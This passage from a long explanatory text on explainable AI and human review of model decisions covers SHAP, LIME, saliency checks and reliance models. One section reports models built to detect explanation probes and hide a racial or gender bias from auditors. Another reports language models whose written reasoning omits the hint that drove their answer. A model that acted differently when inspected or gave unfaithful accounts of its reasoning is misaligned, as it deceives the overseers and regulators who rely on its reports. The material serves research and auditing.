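With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five reruns give a probability of 92%. Searching ten features together takes about 20,000 reruns to reach a probability of just over 90%. A reviewer who doubts one entry can therefore get a direct answer with a few reruns, while an open-ended search for anything suspicious takes far more.

### Knowing something about the model first

How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the reviewer already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* starts with every model the reviewer considers possible that gives the observed prediction, then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. It defines the explanation as informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases than the original set could. This is a weak requirement, because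 almost any reduction satisfies it.

SHAP fails even this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its output for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other cases into tiny boxes that contain none of those inputs, then predict anything for those cases without changing the SHAP values. If the reviewer knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative, because the tree can make only a limited number of boxes.

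A counterfactual, an altered case with a different outcome, is similarly uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest to the original case is informative, because no closer case can have a different outcome. In practice, programs find counterfactuals with approximate searches that don't provide this guarantee.

### Duplicate features and unwanted comparisons

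Kumar and colleagues also show that attributions can change when the system's decisions do not. Suppose the loan file records the missed payment twice, once as "missed payment" and once as "account in arrears", and the two entries always match. Suppose also that SHAP handles absent features by averaging over people who share the known ones, so that knowing either entry reveals the other. If the scores for partly known files stay as they were, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give:

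| | Payment recorded once | Payment recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Missed payment | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| Account in arrears | – | 0.083 |

The system gives every real applicant the same score in both versions. But a reviewer looking at the longer chart would see debt as nearly three times as important as the missed payment and have less reason to check the false entry. The same problem can arise in a discrimination audit if one of the duplicate features is a protected characteristic and the other is a stand-in for it.

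Filling in absent features with other people's values also has a drawback, because the explanation then depends on how the system treats combinations of values that were not in its training data.

The reference point can also produce a comparison that doesn't answer the reviewer's question. If all four versions of the original loan file are equally common, the average score is 0.35. SHAP would then divide the difference between 0.60 and 0.35, although no applicant scores 0.35. The reviewer probably wants to know why this applicant was not approved, which calls for a comparison with someone who was.

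*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones, where a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that is enough to determine the output. This objection is serious for a reviewer who wants to know which facts were enough for a decline, but less serious for one who wants to divide a score among the features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

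### Narrower questions that attributions can answer

Many of these failures come from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for, as Sarpong and Commey argue. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values have a clear meaning in some narrow settings. For instance, if the score is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also calculate and state which conclusions it supports.

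In one of their examples, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor might infer that similar patients have similar values, or that the predicted risk would be higher if this patient were older. The first inference requires the SHAP values to be stable among similar patients. The second requires the model to be at least approximately additive among such patients, meaning that age has the same effect whatever the other features are. In one of the examples, the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but increasing this patient's age lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because the SHAP values of the other features also change when age does.

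The proposed card plots the values for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It also shows a band containing every change in prediction caused by changing the age of any of these patients. The doctor can read the plot as roughly the effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one only if the band is narrow.

A similar card for a rejected loan applicant recommends opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks. It says that the advice holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the decision. The provider can check these conditions because it has the model, while the applicant or doctor usually can't. Günther and colleagues accept that, for complex models, the card may only show that the usual interpretation is wrong.

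### Heat maps from models with random weights

A program with no access to a model could still draw a convincing heat map that covers the right part of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new heat map with the original after each step. A map that depends on the learned weights should change a great deal.

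Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version that brought out the tiger cat's stripes, also failed. The details that make its maps look more precise come largely from edges in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector produced similar pictures.

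In the ImageNet experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map after several parts of the network were randomized. But the signs of the values changed, and the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A reviewer who saw only the brightness of the map could mistake it for an explanation from the working network.

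In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, so the networks learned nothing about which images belong to which class. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit.

Researchers still use the weight test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a model that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.39 with the final classifying layer randomised, and between 0.15 and 0.18 with the middle and early layers randomised too. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.75 with the final layer randomised and 0.81 with the next one randomised as well, and it dropped to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when further layers were randomised. SmoothGrad had marked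 the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, so a developer who judged by location alone would have preferred it.

More recent work also casts doubt on how to score the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high, because some structure from the image survives when the upper layers are random. A method can therefore look worse on this test than it is, so the paper leaves out one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map that depends on the network's weights could still highlight the wrong region.

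### Models built to hide a bias

LIME and SHAP run the system on altered inputs, many of which don't look like real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this to build models that behave differently when someone is explaining them. Their first dataset described 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and their biased model classified defendants by race alone. They trained a second program to tell real cases from altered ones and combined it with the biased model. The combined system used race for real cases and an invented feature unrelated to race for altered ones.

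With this disguise, LIME ranked the invented feature as the most important in every test case from the Florida data. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. The disguised system still made the same decision as the biased one in every real test case.

SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked race as the most important feature in 84% of the Florida cases, or 67% when the disguise used two invented features. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's resistance to completeness, which tends to spread the attributions across several features. The disguise was also less exact, matching the biased model on only 91% of the test cases. On German credit data, where the hidden feature was gender, the disguise worked in 91% of cases against LIME and 85% against SHAP.

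Later studies have repeated the attack and looked for defences. In ten experiments on credit and criminal justice models, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden feature first at most 5% of the time, with one exception. Its own method gave importance only to the hidden feature. *SHLIME* (2025) found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias better than either method alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested a measure of explanation quality that always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. These defences worked against a known attack, but someone could design a new disguise with them in mind.

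Most reviewers don't work with systems built to deceive them. The experiments matter most to a regulator or a buyer who relies on the vendor's word, because a system can discriminate even if its SHAP chart shows no sign of it. Comparing the system's decisions on real applicants who are alike except for the protected characteristic would be a stronger check, because the disguised system is still biased when it processes real applications.

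### When methods disagree about the same case

Even without deception, two explanation methods can give a reviewer different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

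The interviewees looked at which features ranked highest, usually the top five or ten, and at their order and direction. They rarely compared the numbers themselves, since they knew that LIME weights and Shapley values measure different things. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

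Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. They applied the measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data.

Researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They build models and use such tools for a living, so a loan officer or a radiologist is unlikely to do better without help.

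LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME's weights depend on how much it counts distant files and SHAP's values depend on the reference applicant. When this happens, it helps a reviewer more to decide what they want to know, such as whether the missed payment changed the decision, and then test that directly, since asking which method is right won't settle the conflict.

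*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that an explanation can change even when the explanation method stays the same. It sorted numerical features into bins, such as income bands, and compared explanations for 120 cases. With three bins, the SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the list, even where the prediction hardly changed. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same input. The features at the top of the list did not change, which is somewhat reassuring for reviewers who read only the first three.

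The choice of model can matter more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that their explanations could differ. If a lender replaces its model with another that makes the same decision about an applicant, the stated reasons may change although nothing about the applicant has. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but the reviewer can't treat either as the reason the applicant is a bad risk.

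### Whether written reasoning admits to what it used

Researchers test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models with cues such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote arguments for the wrong answers and rarely mentioned the cue. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering. In many settings, the models mentioned the cue in fewer than 20% of the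 cases where they had used it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 open-weight models in 2026 and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The paper also cites an experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. This is a plausible side effect, since such training doesn't reward accurate reports of how the model reached its answer. A reviewer using a different model can't assume that these rates apply to it.

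The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. A person or, more often, another program has to decide whether a rationale discloses that the model used the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the result changes with the classifier used, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. The type of hint matters too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but the study used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

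Planted hints are also artificial. A model that doesn't mention a planted hint might still describe its reasoning accurately when there is no hint, and a model that discloses hints might leave out other influences. *Lie to Me* distinguishes disclosing hints from faithfulness in general, and cites another study that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too.

Other researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then check whether the answer changes. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, that step probably had little influence. In one 2026 study cited by *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, steps stopped influencing the answer 70 to 85% of the way through the text. Another study found that models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning. Much of a long rationale may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

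A reviewer can run a small version of the hint test. Suppose a loan file contains a colleague's note saying "probably a decline", and the language model recommends a decline, giving the applicant's debt as the reason. The reviewer can delete the note and run the file through the model several times. If the recommendation usually changes, the note influenced it and the rationale left that out.

### Plausible, faithful and checkable

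A rationale is plausible if it gives the kind of reason a competent person would accept, whether or not it is faithful. Its claims are checkable if the reviewer can compare them with the case, regardless of their origin.

In the loan example, a rationale that cites the missed payment is plausible and faithful, but the bank's records show that its claim is false. The rationale would still get a perfect score on a test of faithfulness.

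An unfaithful rationale can still help a radiologist check a scan. Suppose a model flags a bleed because of a label on the image that marks emergency department patients, but its rationale describes a bright area beside the left ventricle. The radiologist can look at that area and, if they see a bleed there, accept the output on that evidence. A rationale such as "the overall pattern suggests bleeding" doesn't tell them where to look, even if it is faithful.

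A rationale can be accurate in every detail and still omit facts that point the other way, so a reviewer who checks its claims also has to look for those facts independently. Checking the claims also doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful to how the system reached its prediction, which matters when the question is about the system. A clinical lead deciding whether to suspend the software needs to know that it relies on the emergency label, even if its descriptions are often correct.

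### From the model to the decision

The tests in this section can expose a mismatch between an explanation and a model, but they can't show whether the explanation helps a reviewer decide better. A reviewer can misuse a faithful explanation, for instance by subtracting a correct SHAP value from the score, and can ignore an unfaithful one. Mismatches can still affect decisions. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) found in a bird identification study with 136 participants that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

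## Models of how a reviewer should combine an explanation with other knowledge

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the reviewer information about whether this output is right, and even a perfectly faithful explanation may not do that. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who already has the features of the case and the system's prediction. A program computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation contains no information about the outcome that they lack. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who has every feature the system used.

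This ideal reviewer knows how often every combination of features and outcomes occurs and can work out what each one implies. No loan officer can do that, so an explanation can still help. For example, an attribution might draw attention to one false entry among forty, which the officer could in principle have found without it. Guo and colleagues suggest estimating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. They first calculate how much better an ideal reviewer would do with the features than with no information about the case. Then they calculate how much of this gain people achieve unaided. If people already achieve nearly all of it, no explanation can help much.

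The reviewer's knowledge of the task also matters. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) concludes that without it, explanations can improve people's understanding of how a model decides but not of when it is wrong. This is why only someone who knew what the words meant could spot the newsgroup classifier's bad reasons.

An explanation can supply useful information in three ways. It can expose a wrong or missing input, such as the missed payment wrongly recorded in the loan file. It can let the reviewer check the answer itself. It can also show which of the facts the reviewer knows the system has already used.

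### Making the answer checkable

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Their main example is a system that reports whether a maze has a path to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Some famous problems in computer science are also easier to check than to solve. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take exponential time, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

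A system that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose a system labels only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always let a person tell whether a label is right. A person who labels 80% of images correctly without help can accept the system's correct labels and label the remaining images themselves, for a total accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

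An explanation often lets a reviewer verify only part of an AI's answer. If the AI draws a path through a maze and the path crosses a wall, the reviewer knows that this path fails, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit does little to show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that the system would have to show the shortest path to each of the three.

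Most decisions that people review are harder to check than the solution to a maze. For example, nobody can check on the day of a loan application whether the borrower will repay. The system may also be wrong for a believable reason, as when it classifies a hostile film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and a reviewer who notices the bad reason has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

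Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement. They point out that a warning about a system's low accuracy doesn't verify any individual answer, but it could lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. The loan case supports them, because the explanation leads the reviewer to an error in the file without showing whether the applicant will repay. Verifiability is still a good guide to where explanations can help most, because a reviewer who can check the answer doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be right.

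### Updating the system's past record

When reviewers can't check the answer, they can start from the system's past record and adjust it for what else they know. Suppose software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, and its marks at this confidence level have been right 80% of the time. The radiologist knows from the patient's notes, which the software doesn't read, that the patient has no symptoms and came for a routine check. These facts are six times as likely if the mark is wrong as if it is right.

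Of 100 such marks, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If the facts hold for 12 of the 20 wrong marks (60%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%), they hold for 20 marks in all, of which 8 are right. The chance that this mark is right has fallen from 80% to 40%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds that the system is right = past odds × P(facts | right) / P(facts | wrong) = (80/20) × (1/6) = 2/3

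Odds of 2 to 3 are a chance of 40%.

Now suppose instead that the bright spot has sharp edges, which are three times as likely if there is no bleed, and that the patient has no symptoms, which is twice as likely if there is no bleed. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, they again multiply to a factor of six. But the software examined the edges and marked the spot anyway, so its confidence already takes them into account, and only the factor of two from the lack of symptoms is new. The odds that the mark is right are 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a 67% chance.

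The factor of six was correct for patients in general, but the radiologist needs the factor for patients whose scans the software has marked. An explanation can help by showing which facts the system used. A list of inputs would show that the software never read the notes, but a heat map over the spot would not show whether it took the edges into account. To test whether a system used a fact in a loan file, the reviewer can change the entry and rerun the system.

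The calculation assumes that the software weighed the edges properly. If it weighed them badly, some of that factor of three is still new information. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the factors, but few reviewers have counts like 12 in 20 and 8 in 80. With a factor of three instead of six, the first answer would be 57%, and with a factor of twelve it would be 25%. The past record doesn't apply to an output based on a false input, so the reviewer should then start from the corrected rerun.

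### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist who settles on 40% in the second case has counted the edges twice. This error, called correlation neglect, is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts. It can also make a reviewer too confident when the system agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two flags based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if both flags always come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%.

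Amin and colleagues use a simple model to work out when this error makes advice harmful. The reviewer has to estimate a number, and the loss is the squared error. The reviewer and the system each average some clues from a common pool. Their precisions, τ_H for the reviewer and τ_A for the system, are proportional to how many clues each has, and τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would know beforehand. The overlap λ is the share of the system's clues that the reviewer already has. A reviewer who treats the two averages as independent has an expected loss of

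1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term would be the whole loss if the evidence were independent. The second is the loss added by overlap. The reviewer alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the system alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the best arrangement depends on the system's precision:

| System's precision | Reviewer alone | System alone | Reviewer with advice | Best |
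|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | Reviewer alone |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Reviewer with advice |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | System alone |

Amin and colleagues call these three regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. Here advice starts to help at a precision of 0.67, and from about 1.11 the system alone does better than the reviewer with advice. If the overlap is below one half, there is no impairment, and advice helps until the system does better alone. If the overlap is above a second limit (0.75 with these values), the reviewer with advice never does better than both the reviewer alone and the system alone. A reviewer who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with advice, so both impairment and automation come from the reviewer's error in allowing for it.

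The harm from weak advice is small in this example. With an overlap of two thirds, advice never raises the loss above about 0.51, and with complete overlap the loss reaches at most 0.56. The model assumes bell-shaped errors and a reviewer who knows exactly how precise both sources are. Real reviewers often don't know this, and may give a system far too much or too little weight regardless of the overlap.

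Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and treat trust separately. The reviewer adds the evidence from both sources as log-odds and can multiply the system's share by a trust factor. A factor below 1 discounts the system's evidence, which can partly cancel double counting. In one example, a reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, the system is right 68% of the time, and the reviewer already knows 80% of the system's clues. By their formula, a reviewer who ignores this overlap and gives the advice full weight is right 79.4% of the time. Giving it a quarter of that weight raises accuracy to 80.2%, almost exactly the best that any weighting of the two could achieve.

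Kong and colleagues estimate from an existing experiment that people gave a chatbot's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. The overlap was fairly small, so they could measure trust well but learn little about whether people noticed the overlap. Telling reviewers to trust a system more would help if they discount new evidence, but make things worse if they count old evidence twice.

### When to escalate

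The reviewer's best choice depends on both the chance that the system is right and the loss from each option. Suppose either kind of wrong final decision carries a loss of 10, and asking a senior colleague carries a loss of 2. If p is the chance that the system is right, accepting its decision has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), and overriding a yes-or-no decision has an expected loss of 10p.

| Chance that the system is right | Accept | Override | Escalate |
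|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Escalating has the lowest expected loss when p is between 20% and 80%. The radiologist should therefore escalate at both 40% and 67%, so double counting doesn't change the decision here. It would change the decision on a night shift with nobody to ask, because the radiologist would override the mark at 40% but accept it at 67%.

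These limits hold only if the senior colleague is always right. If the colleague is wrong one time in ten, the expected cost of escalation rises from 2 to 3, and the range in which the radiologist should escalate narrows to between 30% and 70%. The two kinds of error may also have different costs. If dismissing a real bleed costs 50, the radiologist should override only when the chance that the mark is right is below 4%. In practice, a reviewer may respond instead to personal consequences, such as having to justify an override in writing when accepting needs no justification.

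This way of deciding also changes what counts as appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation to approve. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the first approval is appropriate reliance and the second is over-reliance, although no reviewer could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance", under which reliance is appropriate if following the system could be expected to give the better result at the time.

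### When to halt

Halting requires evidence about the system's error rate, which a reviewer can get by checking a random sample of its decisions. Suppose the system is supposed to be wrong 20% of the time. A sample of 20 cases should then contain about four errors. The chance of nine or more is

Σₖ₌₉²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.01

A hospital could therefore suspend the software until someone has checked it whenever a sample of 20 contains nine or more errors. This rule would cause a needless suspension about once in 100 samples. If the hospital drew a new sample every week, though, it would have a 41% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year.

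The sample is also too small to catch many real problems. If the error rate had doubled to 40%, the chance of finding nine or more errors would still be only 40%. With 100 cases and a limit of 30 errors, the chance of a false alarm would remain about 1%, and the chance of catching a doubled error rate would be over 98%.

None of this works for cases that a reviewer picked because they looked odd. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, as expected, and that 40% of the wrong decisions look odd but only 10% of the right ones do. Then 80 wrong decisions and 80 right ones look odd, so half of the odd-looking cases are errors. A sample of 20 of them has about a 75% chance of containing nine or more errors, even though the system is no worse than before. Overrides have the same problem, and some are themselves mistakes.

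Errors also tend to come in groups. Twenty files from a single bank may all contain the same recording fault, so they provide much less evidence about the system than twenty unrelated files. Odd cases and clusters still help reviewers find what is wrong. If explanations of several false marks all point to the label for emergency patients, the clinical lead can remove the label and rerun those scans. If the marks change, the lead has a reason to halt that doesn't depend on counting errors.

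### Choosing which facts to show

In the models so far, the reviewer can see every relevant fact, but real files are often too long for that. Many displays show only a few facts, and the reviewer has to guess about the rest. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that selects a limited number of facts from each file and leaves the decision to a person. They distinguish naive reviewers, who take the displayed facts at face value, from sophisticated ones, who also consider why the algorithm chose them.

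In a version of one of their examples, a file records whether debt is high and whether a payment was missed, and all four combinations are equally common. The display has room for only one fact. It shows the debt if the two answers are the same and the payment record if they differ. A sophisticated reader who sees "high debt" knows that a payment was also missed. A naive reader still thinks the chance of a missed payment is 50%.

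A display designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones. Suppose one fact is worth 0 or 1 and the other 0 or 9, and the display shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. Sophisticated readers can work out both values exactly. Naive readers have an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the display always showed the second fact. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best display for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the display shows only one fact, so no efficient general method is known. For naive readers and a small fixed number of facts, a computer can try every selection.

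When the facts are independent, the best fact to show a naive reader is the most surprising one in the applicant's file. If half of all applicants have high debt and 5% have a missed payment, a display that always shows the same fact should show debt, because it varies more across applicants. But a display that can choose a fact for each applicant should show the missed payment when there is one.

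Showing more of a file can make a naive reader's estimate worse. Suppose three kinds of file are equally common: one with only high debt, one with only a missed payment and one with neither. Before seeing anything, a reader puts the chance of a missed payment at one third. If the file has neither problem and the display shows only that debt is low, the reader raises that chance to one half, which is further from the truth. Also showing that no payment was missed would remove the error.

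Guo and Spiess found a similar effect in a simulation with 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's value and characteristics, and the loss was scaled so that having no information gave a loss of 1. Showing ten features chosen separately for each home reduced the loss to 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the same ten features every time and 0.24 for all 43. But the algorithm used the home's actual value to choose the features. A lender's system could not select facts this way, because whether the applicant will repay is not yet known.

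Real readers are probably a mixture of the two types. Someone who sees the top three features on a chart may assume that everything else in the file is normal, which is reasonable only if the program selects features for being unusual. Sophisticated readers can do worse than naive ones if they are wrong about the selection rule or the population. In the housing simulation, they did slightly worse on the real homes because the statistical model behind their inferences didn't quite fit the data.

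### Keeping the two judgements separate

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by not showing the reviewer the system's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides without seeing the system's answer.

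Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the system. If all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the system are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. For a reviewer who gets advice, the formula is

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aR

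Here R is how often the reviewer adopts correct advice that conflicts with their own answer, and F is how often they adopt wrong advice. The two formulas give the same result when R and 1 − F both equal h. To match the tree, the advised reviewer therefore has to resolve conflicts with the system as accurately as a colleague would judge the case from scratch.

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people who received advice that conflicted with their own judgment adopted it 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, if people alone are right 80% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who sees the system's advice would be right 84.5% of the time. The tree would be right 92.8% of the time, but would need a second person in 26% of cases.

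The independence assumption overstates the tree's accuracy, because cases that mislead the system are often hard for people as well. When Berger and colleagues combined recorded human judgements in this way, the second person was right in 71% of disagreements where the system was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Using these two rates in the example, with everything else unchanged, lowers the tree's accuracy to 88.5%, which is still better than advice but worse than the system alone. The tree also does badly when people are close to guessing. If they are right 51% of the time and the system 87%, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only 69%.

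The tree uses no explanation, so it also lacks the benefits an explanation can bring. If both people read the same false entry in the loan file, the procedure doesn't prompt either of them to check it.

### Conditions for complementarity

The accuracy of the person and the system does not determine whether they will do better together, because the result depends on how they settle disagreements. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive exact conditions for yes-or-no decisions. They first assume that when the person and the system agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Complementarity then requires two things:

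- Human correction: when the final decision follows the person against the system, the person is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the system against the person, the system is right more often than not.

The proof mostly consists of counting right answers. If the person and the system always keep an answer they share, the final decision can differ from the system's only when the person overrules it. Each correct override adds one right answer to the system's total, and each wrong one removes one. The same reasoning applies to the person's total when the two disagree and the final decision follows the system. If the system is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is enough, because a pair that beats the system also beats the person.

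Suppose that in 100 cases the reviewer is right on 80 and the system on 90. Both are right on 74, only the reviewer on 6, and only the system on 16. The reviewer would be correct to override the system in at most 6 cases and wrong to override it in 16. A reviewer who overrides it in half of each of these two groups gets 85 right, fewer than the system alone. One who overrides it in 5 of the 6 and only 4 of the 16 gets 91 right. The better the system is compared with the reviewer, the more selective the reviewer has to be about overriding it.

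Real reviewers sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the system gave. Campagner and colleagues therefore also give a general condition for a reviewer using the system to do better than either alone. The net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from changing shared answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, doctors changed 16 correct shared answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong shared answers to correct ones, a net loss of 6. Their gains from the two kinds of correction were 36 and 33, so doctors using the system did better than either the doctors or the system alone.

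That study was one of seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, and complementarity appeared in three of them. In the other four, the system was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that correction failed mainly because clinicians also overruled the system when it was right. In the knee-scan study, radiologists kept their correct answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases, but adopted correct advice in only 46 of 284. In the other three failures, clinicians resisted wrong advice at least 84% of the time and accepted correct advice at most 41% of the time.

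## Experiments that add explanations for lay participants

The calculations in the last section show when an explanation could improve a decision. To test whether it does, researchers often recruit members of the public online, pay them a few dollars and give them a task that needs little training, such as judging whether a product review is positive.

### The standard design

Researchers choose cases with known answers and randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the system's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Suppose the first group gets 70 cases in 100 right, the second 80 and the third 81. The third group beats the first by 11 cases, but ten of those come from the prediction. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers must compare the second and third groups, which differ only in whether participants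 see one.

Even that comparison can mislead if the system is much more accurate than the participants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that in every one the system would have done better still without the people. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, while the system was right 87% of the time. Under those conditions, anything that persuades people to follow the system will look helpful. Suppose an explanation makes people accept *d* percentage points more of the system's right predictions and *d* points more of its wrong ones. If the system is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, accuracy changes by

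*ad* − (1 − *a*)*d* = *d*(2*a* − 1)

With *a* = 0.87 and *d* = 10, accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even though the explanation hasn't helped anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones. Researchers can detect this only by reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions.

Lay participants also differ from working reviewers in what they know. They usually see only the file the system used, so they couldn't catch an error like the false missed payment. These studies therefore test whether an explanation helps people check an answer or weigh the facts on the screen. They provide little evidence about whether it would help someone combine those facts with their own knowledge, so a null result doesn't rule that out. Participants also usually can't escalate a case or halt the system, and in most of these studies nobody loses a loan or a job when a participant misjudges a case.

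### Explanations that raised acceptance, right or wrong

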